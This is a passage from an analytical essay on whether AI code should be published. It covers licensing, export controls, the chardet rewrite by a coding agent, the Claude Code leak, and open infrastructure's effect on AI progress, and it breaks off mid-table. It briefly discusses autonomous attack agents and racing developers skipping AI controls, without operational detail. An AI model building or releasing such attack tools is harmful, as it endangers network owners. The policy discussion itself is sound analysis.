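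Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turned the scrutiny argument into a formula. They wrote it for model weights, but it works equally well for code:

*S*(total) = *S*(firm) + Ω × *S*(public)

*S*(firm) is the developer's own expertise in checking the system, and *S*(public) is everybody else's. Ω runs from 0 for a closed system to 1 for a fully open one, so opening a system adds outside checkers. It also adds users in many industries and countries, whose failures everyone can learn from. Catalini and colleagues concede that openness may make the worst misuse worse, but they say it reduces the average harm. That average includes rare disasters, so the claim holds only if the disasters stay rare or small enough. Catalini and colleagues call the overall balance an empirical question, though they expect it to favour openness because most users act in good faith.

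Not all of these arguments justify publishing everything. Finding faults takes skilled readers, who may be a small part of the public. Leaks show that secrecy sometimes fails, but a thief usually passes stolen code to one government or gang, whereas publication makes it available to all of them.

Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might use open code to build harmful AI. He argued that competent people with good intentions should build powerful AI first, and that their AIs should then stop the others. This plan depends on AI progressing slowly enough for democratic governments to react, which Hibbard expected. He also rejected comparisons with nuclear weapons, which governments keep secret with some success. He reasoned that people who control nuclear weapons have reasons not to use them because the weapons only destroy, while an elite could use a powerful AI selfishly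 every day without losing anything.

### The case for withholding

Opponents of publication reason in steps:

1. Whoever has a system's source code can launch the system as well as inspect it.
2. If a developer shares a system that is almost ready, everyone with a copy can decide for themselves when it is safe enough, and can change its goals first.
3. Some of them will be less careful than others, and nobody can make them wait.
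4. The hastiest party therefore decides when the system is launched.

Even if each holder of the code is unlikely to act recklessly, the overall risk grows with the number of holders. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of launching too early, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, the risk is 2% for a single developer and about 64% for 50 holders. These numbers are only an illustration, because real holders influence each other and many couldn't launch anything. A supporter of publishing would also question the 2%, since the risk could be far higher if the only developer is corrupt or reckless, and secrecy would make this harder for outsiders to notice.

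Open-source developers often answer that people can fork a badly run project. A fork protects users, who can switch to the better version, but it doesn't stop a stranger from running the bad one. The fork may still help indirectly, since people with good software can anticipate attacks and build defences.

Another argument for publishing is that shared code prevents any organisation from getting far ahead. This works only if progress is gradual, rival AIs keep each other in check, and nobody adds secret improvements to the shared code. Open licences don't guarantee the last condition, since even the GPL and AGPL allow private modifications.

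In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how shared code could take away a leading developer's option to pause. A developer that finishes a very advanced AI might need six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. If rivals have the same code, pausing for that long gives one of them the lead. In a large enough group of rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls.

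A similar problem arises if safety makes an AI slower. A developer with a long lead could stay ahead even if its safe system ran at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, but in a close race it would fall behind. Bostrom also doubted that many rival AIs would restrain each other. If several labs build on the same code, their AIs may all contain the same flaw.

This matters most if the rivals lack code. Bostrom noted that once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data become the main differences between developers. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he and others expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, and didn't yet know how much computing power it would take. Today a person who downloads a training framework gets almost none of what a leading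 lab needs to train its next model.

Paris and Rismani (2025) argue in *When Openness Fails* that a lack of computing power limits the benefits of openness. A licence may let anyone modify a model, but most people can't if that takes more computing power than they can afford. The same lack limits the harm they can do, but only if they need to train something. Running a finished agent takes far less computing power than training the model behind it.

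### Which parts to open

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others, and Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately.

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main risk | Bostrom's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code and scientific results | Useful techniques spread faster | A closer race, with less room to pause | Good in the near term, worrying when very advanced AI is close |
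| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can improve them | They may reveal other sensitive details | Good, if little else comes out with them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society has more time to prepare | They may speed up the race | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust each other | Little, in his account | Generally welcome |

The table offers a partial answer to Hibbard. The public can learn what a company is building, how capable the system is and who controls it without receiving a copy. But unless someone independent can inspect the system, the public has to trust what the company says about it.

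Bostrom thought outsiders were probably more useful for safety than for performance. Developers get much more objective feedback on performance, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, while insiders have more to gain personally from improving the system's performance. This is a reason to give outside researchers access to the system, but not necessarily to let everybody download it.

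If very advanced AI is still far off, any code that developers publish today will probably have spread widely by the time such AI arrives, so publishing now adds little risk. A developer could publish its code now and stop later. But Bostrom argued that a promise of openness that the developer can withdraw doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and sharing them was a major reason for openness. Apache 2.0 has the same limit, because it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the next version.

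People who work on AI safety disagreed about whether to publish powerful AI code, despite Bostrom's concerns about racing. Krakovna (2016) described this disagreement in *Clopen AI* and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

### Publishing with conditions

Some developers want to publish their work but forbid harmful uses. The best-known licences that do this are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, which come in versions for models, data, applications and source code. A RAIL licence lets people copy, modify and share the work but prohibits certain uses, and anyone who passes the work on must pass on the prohibitions too. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international research project released in 2022, forbids using the model to exploit children or to interpret medical results.

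Such a licence can't meet the Open Source Definition, which says that a licence must not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The definition's defenders may disapprove of some uses themselves, but they worry that every author would draw up a different list of banned uses. A company that combines a hundred components would have to obey all the lists, and a hospital with a good reason to summarise test results might find that one component's licence forbids it.

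Use restrictions also conflict with copyleft. Version 3 of the GPL and AGPL lets recipients remove further restrictions added to the licence. To ban military uses, the owners of OpenCog would have needed a different licence.

Critics also object that criminals ignore licences. To enforce one, a copyright owner has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. A ransomware gang already risks prison, so a copyright lawsuit is unlikely to change its plans. Restrictions on use may work better on companies that trade under their own names and have lawyers who read licences. They could deter a security contractor from selling a surveillance product. They may also deter some legitimate work that comes close to the wording of a prohibition.

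Staged access relies less on the recipient's good behaviour. The developer gives the system to a few people it trusts, watches what happens and then decides whether to give it to more. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes how OpenAI, at the US government's request, released a new generation of models in June 2026 first to a "small group of trusted partners". Those partners used the models through a service. Staged access to source code is harder to control because each partner with a copy could leak it. Partners could instead inspect the code on the developer's own machines, but even announcing that the system exists could attract spies.

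Copyleft can also make a cautious release harder. If a developer builds an agent on somebody else's GPL code and gives copies only to selected partners, those partners are free to publish it.

Hibbard's complaint also applies to staged access, because the developer or the government picks the trusted group. Independent reviewers with published criteria might ease this concern. An article in Just Security suggests judging each model's risks and choosing the release method accordingly, rather than imposing export controls on open models. Another, in Tech Policy Press, argues that any official risk review should apply whether or not a company intends to publish the weights.

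### Why nobody can take code back

A developer who withholds code can still publish it later, but can't recall it once others have downloaded it. Deleting the public repository or changing the licence doesn't affect copies people already have, and a full copy made with Git, the tool most projects use, includes earlier versions and files the developer had deleted. The developer can release a safer version, but people who want to misuse the code have little reason to install it.

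A company can switch off software that runs on its own servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The article contrasts this with Chinese models that Washington can't switch off because customers can download them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise says that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

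Published code cannot be recalled, which gives a cautious developer a reason to wait, especially if a few months of testing would reveal a lot. But waiting also does harm that nobody can reverse. Flaws that outsiders would have found stay in systems people already use, and a company that is ahead may use the time to become impossible to challenge. The argument for waiting is also weak for code that adds little to what is already public, such as a new cluster scheduler, because nobody is likely to need to recall it.

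Alexander is neutral on open weights. He expects governments to ban them after the first serious disaster, and would rather save political effort for risks that come without such a warning. A ban would stop later, more capable releases but do little about copies already in circulation, so his approach works best if the first dangerous release does limited damage.

### What US export rules say about published code

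The Export Administration Regulations control which software and technology people may send out of the United States or share with foreigners. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (text current on 13 August 2026), unclassified software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation says this exempts most open-source software. The general exemption doesn't depend on how powerful the software is.

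Programs that communicate over networks often include encryption software, which has special rules. *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also exempts public encryption source code. The developer has to notify the government by email only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods. The code still counts as public if its owner charges for products that others build with it, so a company can sell commercial licences without losing the exemption.

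The bureau says it controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not because of the ideas it conveys. Opponents of publishing AI code also distinguish between running a program and reading it. The bureau, however, exempts public source code. When it dropped its controls on some compiled encryption programs, it reasoned that anyone could already download them, according to a notice quoted by Visual Compliance, an export-compliance service.

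One category of file stays controlled even when posted online, namely software ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. The government could write a similar exception for AI code, but the August text contains none.

A developer who posts a program publicly needs no export licence, but one who cautiously shares it only with selected partners may need a licence to send it to a foreign partner. This is because the regulations still apply to unpublished code. The rule doesn't mention RAIL licences, but code under one probably counts as published if anyone can download it, because the licence limits what people do with the code, not whom they give it to.

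The order to Anthropic relied partly on a power that covers only items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Published code isn't subject to them, so that power wouldn't cover it. In January 2025, BIS's earlier *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but not on widely available weights, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau withdrew the framework that May.

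A stricter rule could face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

### An evaluation tool, a training framework and an attack agent

The arguments for and against publication apply more strongly to some kinds of code than to others. An evaluation tool tests an AI model and scores its answers. Publishing the tool's code is very useful because outsiders can find scoring bugs that could mislead every lab relying on it, and can check a company's claims about its own model. Someone who runs the tool hastily gets an unreliable score but does no harm.

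Even so, the developer might keep some of the tests private. If a lab trained its model on the published questions, the model's score would mean little, and tests for dangerous abilities may contain working attacks or hazardous instructions. Bostrom supported sharing safety methods but similarly cautioned that they might reveal other things. The developer can still release the scoring program under an ordinary open licence.

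François and colleagues distinguish systems built to cause harm from general-purpose tools that people can misuse, which they compare to a hammer. A training framework such as PyTorch is more like the hammer. A lone criminal without thousands of GPUs gains little from a framework. Large labs already have GPUs and good frameworks, so withholding a routine update would mainly inconvenience universities and startups.

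Suppose a lab finds a way to train a leading model with a tenth of the usual computing power and adds it to its private framework. Publishing the method would let many more organisations catch up, because the shortage of computing power would keep fewer of them out of the race. This is the situation Bostrom worried about. A RAIL licence wouldn't help, because a rival that trains its model too quickly may not be using it for anything on the licence's list of banned uses. The lab would have to choose between withholding the method and accepting a closer race.

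An autonomous attack agent is a program that directs an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in a network without human help. A developer may build one with good intentions, since security teams could use it to test their own systems. Calling it a tool or a weapon doesn't settle much, because a thief can use the same code to rob a bank that it was built to protect.

The case for withholding is strongest here. The agent needs no training run, and only one of perhaps thousands of downloaders has to be malicious. If the agent depends on a closed model, the company running the model can detect abuse and cut off the account, but nobody can do this if the agent works with downloaded weights. CISA's argument that attackers will get the tools anyway still applies if equally good agents are already public, but it is a poor reason to publish the first such agent.

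Defenders need some access, because they can't prepare for an attack they know nothing about. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish. A developer could treat the agent similarly by lending it to the people who maintain widely used software, letting them repair the flaws it finds, and later publishing methods for detecting the agent. An American developer may need export licences to send copies to maintainers abroad, though it would need none to post the agent publicly.

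## Whether licence terms still bind the people who reuse the code

Governments enforce export rules, but a licence depends on a copyright owner who is willing to sue. Licence conditions therefore work only if most people follow them voluntarily and courts support the owner against the rest. Coding agents add another difficulty, because they can rewrite a small program in a few days, and whoever orders the rewrite may not need the owner's permission.

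### How often notices survive

Permissive licences impose few conditions, so failures to comply with them are telling. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced licence texts and copyright notices from datasets to models to applications. They began with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept mainly those that at least one user had liked, that named their training data and that a Python project on GitHub loaded. This left 124,278 chains, containing 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause.

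For those chains, the researchers checked whether each item came with the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

| Item with a permissive label | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The design of the two sites probably explains much of the gap. GitHub users usually add a LICENSE file, while Hugging Face users type a licence name into the header of a description page, which the site shows as a label. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both the text and the notice.

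Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these documents, reuse may fall outside the licence and back under ordinary copyright. That risk may be smaller where the owner chose the label, because a company that marks its own model "Apache 2.0" has told everyone what they may do with it and would have trouble persuading a court otherwise. The missing file is more dangerous when somebody else uploaded the work, because the label may then be wrong.

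The researchers also checked whether copyright notices were kept when models and datasets were reused. For the few models with complete documents, applications that used a model included its notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Models that used a fully documented dataset included its notice in 16 of 58 cases.

These figures don't measure how often people break the law. The search counted only exact wording, so it missed paraphrased credits. More importantly, many applications don't contain the model. Their code downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs, and the licence's conditions on distribution apply only to developers who hand over a copy of the weights, for example by shipping them inside a product.

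Licences are documented much better for code than for data and weights. About three-quarters of the applications had both documents, and earlier research cited by Jewitt and colleagues found incomplete licensing in 7.3% of packages on NPM, the main JavaScript registry, and 13.4% on PyPI, its Python equivalent. These figures cover whether projects document their own licences, and are little evidence of whether people who reuse the code comply. The audit left out copyleft licences, whose breaches are harder to count because companies that break the GPL often do so inside closed products whose source outsiders can't read.

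### A court case over model trains

Owners who sue over missing notices can win. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model railways. A company owned by Matthew Katzer copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names and other notices the licence required. A lower court thought Jacobsen had, at most, a claim for breach of contract. In 2008 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. It held that the licence's terms were conditions on the permission to copy, so ignoring them could infringe copyright.

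A copyright owner who sues for breach of contract over free software may recover almost nothing, since nobody paid for it. A copyright claim gives the owner a better chance of a court order to stop the violation. Damages can also be substantial, as they were in 2024 when a French appeal court ruled against the phone company Orange for violating the GPL on software from a much smaller firm, Entr'Ouvert.

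In both cases, the defendant had copied the owner's code. The harder disputes now concern people who say they copied nothing.

### The chardet rewrite

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the Lesser GPL, having translated it from Mozilla's code. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Many developers wanted chardet in Python's standard library, which ships with the language, but the licence ruled that out. As Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, recounts, Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would relicense the code if he could.

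In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0 under the MIT licence and called it a "ground-up" rewrite. According to *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026), he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the work took about five days. The new version kept the old name and the same functions, so other programs could switch to it without changes. Blanchard measured it as 48 times faster.

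Pilgrim, who had left public life online in 2011, returned to argue that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had "ample exposure" to the original code. He said that "adding a fancy code generator into the mix" gave them no new rights.

Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, quotes much of Blanchard's reply. Blanchard had written a design document, started in an empty repository without the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on GPL or LGPL code. He then reviewed and tested the results. JPlag, a tool that detects plagiarism in source code, found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0 and the previous release, while other releases typically scored between 80% and 93%.

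### Whether the new version is a derivative work

Under US law, a copyright owner has to show that someone copied protected parts of the work. Owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so courts can infer it from access to the original and substantial similarity between the two works.

Companies use clean rooms to defeat that inference. One team studies the old program and writes a specification. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that specification. Compaq cloned the basic software of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982.

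Pilgrim is right that the new version of chardet wasn't written in a clean room, and Blanchard admits it. But Blanchard calls the clean room "a means to an end", which is to produce a program that doesn't derive from the original. Access alone isn't infringement, so someone still has to identify what he copied. Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, said in late March that nobody had identified any copyrightable material from earlier versions in the new one. He saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, though he wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. *The Chardet Controversy*, on the website of the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, describes this as probably the right copyright analysis.

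The similarity score proves less than Blanchard suggests. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score very low, yet most people would call it a derivative work. Pilgrim's own code was a translation, which is why Mozilla's terms bound him. An agent can easily rewrite a program in another style, and a plagiarism detector may not flag the result. The score is good evidence that Claude didn't reproduce the old text, but weaker evidence that it didn't copy the program's structure, which copyright also protects to some extent.

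So it matters what Claude worked from. Willison found in the project's planning notes that Claude had consulted one file of the old code, which lists character sets and their properties. That may not matter much, since the file is largely facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The training data is a harder problem, because Claude very probably saw chardet during training, though outsiders can't confirm it. If a court treats that as access to the code, hardly any agent could produce a clean rewrite of a popular open-source program. If a court ignores it, anyone could use an agent as the second team, which is supposed to write the new code without having seen the old, even if the agent was trained on the old code.

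Chardet 7's use of the same interface, including the same function names, is less of a problem. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of Java's programming interface was fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. That decision depended on the facts of the case, but it makes it hard to challenge chardet 7 on the function names alone.

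The shared project name annoyed people more. Critics asked how a program could be both independent of an earlier work and the next version of it. Chardet's stated reason for keeping the name is that it would let users move over easily. The objection has some moral force, but project names are mostly a matter for trademark law, and after 14 years of maintenance Blanchard may have as good a claim to the name as anyone.

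OSnews' *The great license-washing has begun* compares the rewrite to copying a classmate's homework and changing the words. The comparison would be fair if Claude had started from the old code. Blanchard says it didn't, and the comparison isn't evidence either way.

### Who owns code that a machine wrote

American copyright requires a human author. Blanchard said he had not written the code by hand but was "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating" on it. It is uncertain whether that makes him the author of all the code or only of the parts he shaped himself.

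If nobody owns the copyright in the new chardet, its MIT licence has no effect, and Blanchard can't sue anyone for leaving out the notice it requires. On 24 March chardet changed to 0BSD, a permissive licence that doesn't require a notice. *The Chardet Controversy* describes this as an attempt to sidestep the authorship question. It also calls that question a red herring in the dispute with Pilgrim, since code with no copyright of its own can still infringe somebody else's.

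Unowned code is a much bigger problem for a copyleft project than for a permissively licensed one. If agents write most of the new code in a GPL program and courts refuse to recognise an author, a company could copy those parts into a closed product without sharing its source code. The project could enforce its licence only on the parts that people wrote or substantially shaped.

### What the courts have decided so far

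No court or copyright authority appears to have ruled on chardet. Corbet expected the licence change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work. In August, chardet still listed the 0BSD licence.

The decision closest to this question came on 16 September 2026, in *Doe v. GitHub*. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding assistants Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their open-source code without its notices. They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) rather than an ordinary infringement claim. Section 1202 forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* suggests they chose it for the money, since the DMCA allows up to $25,000 for each violation.

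The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim. It reasoned that Copilot writes new text instead of retrieving stored files, and that nobody can remove a notice from something that never had one. The court described Copilot as "learning from existing works and then creating new works", in a passage quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief against the claim.

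The court's description helps Blanchard's supporters less than it seems to, because the judges took it from the programmers' own complaint and expressly declined to say whether the output infringes copyright. They also said that small cosmetic changes wouldn't protect someone who copied a work wholesale and removed its notice. According to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of DMCA CMI Removal Claim*, a plaintiff who could show that the output was a copy might get a different result.

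### Training on copyleft code

The programmers also complained that the companies stripped notices from the code before training on it. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this because the programmers had not corrected the lower court when it repeatedly said the case wasn't about training. The programmers' contract claims, which rest on the open-source licences themselves, are still before the lower court.

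*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that, among the popular code models it examined, only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid copyleft code. It also described cases in which Copilot copied other people's code verbatim or credited the wrong author. Verbatim copying seems to be uncommon when people ask for ordinary functions. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT returned code close to a copyleft original in at most 3.35% of cases. The risk rose when the prompt included more of the surrounding program. Today's agents read whole repositories, so they usually have much more context than the model had in that experiment.

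Nothing in the GPL forbids training, and a model developer has no obligations under it unless the model or its answers count as a modified version of the program. In the United States, the developer can also argue that training is fair use. In 2025 Meta won with that argument in a case about its training data, while a court rejected it from Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw. This autumn an appeals court also ruled against Ross. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect other parties to test its reasoning almost immediately.

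Shanklin, Hine and colleagues propose a contextual copyleft licence, which would extend the duty to share from the code to generative models trained on it. A lab could still train on the code, but it would have to make the resulting model open. This fits the aim of copyleft much better than a ban on training would, because copyleft requires sharing and doesn't restrict use.

The proposal depends on whether the lab needs permission to train on the code. If training is fair use, the lab can train without accepting the licence, and the new clause binds it only if a court treats the licence as a contract that the lab agreed to. The contract claims in *Doe v. GitHub* may give an early indication of whether courts will do so.

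Owners would also have to find out that a lab had used their code. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare any training dataset, and closed labs publish less. Finally, a lab could leave the code out. One missing library would hardly affect a large model, so the licence would need wide adoption before any lab opened a model in order to use the code. A developer who mainly wants to keep their work out of closed models might be happy for labs to leave it out.

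### The Claude Code leak

Owners of closed code used to have better protection against rewriting, because nobody could read it. Anthropic lost that protection for Claude Code on 31 March 2026, a few weeks after the chardet release, when version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets developers turn compressed code back into readable text. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leak contained more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and that users had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data had leaked, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*.

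Anthropic then sent takedown notices under another part of the DMCA, which lets owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. According to intelligibberish's blog post *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked 512,000 Lines of Claude Code Source*, the weakest of these sources, some of the repositories were legitimate, and Anthropic later cut the request to 96 copies and adaptations.

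Takedowns can remove copies from sites that honour them, but they work less well against rewrites. Within days, developers had published claw-code, a rewrite of the program first in Python and then in Rust, which collected over 100,000 stars on GitHub. intelligibberish calls such projects clean-room versions, but the label fits only if the people or agents who wrote them hadn't read the leaked files.

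Anthropic would face much the same argument as Pilgrim. The developers could say that their code shares little text with the original, and Anthropic would have to show that they took protected structure and not just ideas. It might also have to prove that it owns the code. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* raises that doubt, which is reasonable to the extent that Claude wrote Claude Code. Anthropic could also bring a trade-secret claim, which no open-source owner has, but few judges would readily call code secret after tens of thousands of people had downloaded it.

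A legal rule that lets Blanchard keep his licence would therefore also make it easier to clone the tool he used.

### Two opposite responses

Antfly, a database for AI applications, used the Elastic License until October 2026, when the company moved everything to Apache 2.0. In *How Antfly learned to stop worrying and love Apache 2.0*, chief executive McDermott (2026) explains that the company had feared a cloud provider would host the database before Antfly had built its own business. A licence that restricts such hosting protects a company "if the code is the hard part to copy". Competitors used to need years to write their own database, but McDermott thinks agents have made this much faster. The restriction was therefore protecting little, and users kept asking for open source. Antfly now charges for running the database.

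This argument doesn't depend on how courts decide the chardet dispute, because a cloud provider can have its agents write a new database without reading any of Antfly's code, which would be lawful under any view. However, McDermott's estimate of how fast a competitor could do this is a guess, and an executive has good reasons to present a licence change as a sign of confidence. Small companies also gain more from new users than they lose to a cloud provider that may never notice them. Elastic, with a large business to protect, might judge differently.

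Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's own chips, announced in November in its *Progress Report* (2026) that all its code would move from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project's complaint that people had taken unfinished features and published them without credit, or in a form "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin".

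Asahi Linux said the MIT licence "explicitly allows this", which is only partly true, because publishing the code without its notice already broke the licence. The GPL will prohibit anyone from distributing a closed product that contains Asahi's future code, which MIT did not. It won't help much against rewriting, because neither licence applies to a rewrite that isn't a derivative work, and the MIT notice condition already applied to one that is. The old versions also stay under MIT. It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* notes that Asahi named nobody and didn't explain how it would relicense existing contributions.

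### Who loses if rewriting is lawful

Copyleft licences lose the most force when agents can rewrite code. The startup with the new scheduler could tell an agent to rebuild an AGPL inference server from the server's documentation and tests, and would then not have to give its API customers any source code. Copyleft projects are also the easiest to rewrite because their source and tests are public, while the startup can keep its scheduler hidden on its servers. Having many copyright owners would also protect Slurm less, because agents make it cheaper for NVIDIA to replace the code they own.

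Ultralytics and other companies that sell exceptions to copyleft would also lose revenue, because customers buy an exception only if it costs less than avoiding the AGPL another way. Use-restricted code licences like RAIL would also be weaker, since a rewritten program wouldn't inherit the list of banned uses. Source-available licences would lose some of their value, as Antfly concluded. Permissive projects would lose only attribution, and companies that charge for hosting or support would lose very little.

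Small libraries that seldom change are much more exposed to these losses than large infrastructure is. chardet does one well-defined job, and its 3,138 test files quickly show whether a new version works. A replacement for vLLM would need the constant testing that already makes a full fork expensive. *The Chardet Controversy* argues that rewriting purely to escape copyleft usually costs more than complying, because the new version needs its own maintenance and has to earn users' trust. That is probably still true of large infrastructure, though agents now do much of the maintenance too.

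To settle the question, a court would have to decide an ordinary copyright claim in a case like chardet's, where the developer knows the original well, the model trained on it, and the new code shares its behaviour but almost none of its text. The court would have to decide whether training counts as access, and whether to compare the structure of the two programs as well as their text. If it found infringement because of training alone, copyleft would recover most of its force, as would the claims of those who own leaked code. If it compared only the text, developers could lawfully rewrite nearly anything they can read. If it took a position in between, and the outcome depended on how the developer instructed the agent and which files the agent opened, records like Blanchard's planning notes would become the main evidence. Corbet thinks a series of conflicting decisions is more likely than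 a single clear one.

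## Whether open infrastructure speeds up AI development, and for whom

If agents can lawfully rewrite most open code, licences will stop fewer people from reusing it, so the effect of free infrastructure on the pace of AI development will matter more. Supporters and critics of openness both tend to assume that it speeds up development, but they can mean different things. They may mean that engineers finish jobs sooner because somebody else wrote the tools, that the most advanced models improve sooner, or that the labs that are behind catch up with those ahead. Evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the others. For example, a free tool that helps every lab equally doesn't help the ones behind catch up.

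### Faster work for each user

The cleanest test is a field experiment in Yue, Hamilton and Bojinov's *Nailing Prediction*, run as a data-science contest to build the most accurate predictive model. One group of teams could use ready-made machine-learning libraries, while the other had restricted access to them. The teams with the libraries did 30% better on log-loss, a score that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Yue and colleagues judged this equivalent to having ten times as much training data. Teams with strong general skills lost less from the restriction, while teams already familiar with the libraries gained a lot from having them.

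The contest took place before coding agents could write a usable library on request, as Claude did for chardet in about five days, so a team without the libraries would probably be at less of a disadvantage today. A contest entry also needs far less computing power than a language model, so the experiment can't show how much good tools help when chips are the main constraint.

Langenkamp and Yue (2022) interviewed AI researchers and developers for *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*. They concluded that open tools create value by setting common standards, making experiments easier and giving companies something to build on. Interviews are good for finding such mechanisms but can't show how much slower the field would have been without open tools.

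In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that companies would need to spend $8.8 trillion if each had to develop the open-source software it uses for itself. According to the summary quoted by Willison (2024), 5% of developers created 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value. The researchers combined data on open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code behind their websites (The Decoder, *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*).

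The larger figure probably exaggerates the saving, because without free software most companies would buy a shared product from a vendor rather than write their own. The estimate also ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on its assumptions, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't try to measure speed, and their figures aren't specific to AI.

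In September 2026, AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, then used it on idle machines to split very large numbers into their prime factors. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can do this to the numbers it uses, and researchers compete to factor a published set of challenge numbers. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September.

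Nobody attempted the same thing without the open code, so any estimate of the time it saved is a guess. But an agent that has to move a program to a different kind of chip needs source code it can read and change, so a closed program would have made the job much harder. Anyone can get the code, but Lu and Weis also worked for companies with spare GPUs, which far fewer people have. Weis said that many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys, which is roughly the current limit.

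### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a longer history of what happens when people share training code. Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019, on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The run ends when the model reaches a validation loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Every record comes with its code, so the next contestant can start from it.

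METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. By July there were 82 records and the speed-up had reached 33-fold, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

METR also sorted the changes by where the idea came from. The factors multiply together to give the total, apart from rounding.

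| Where the idea came from | Speed-up | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
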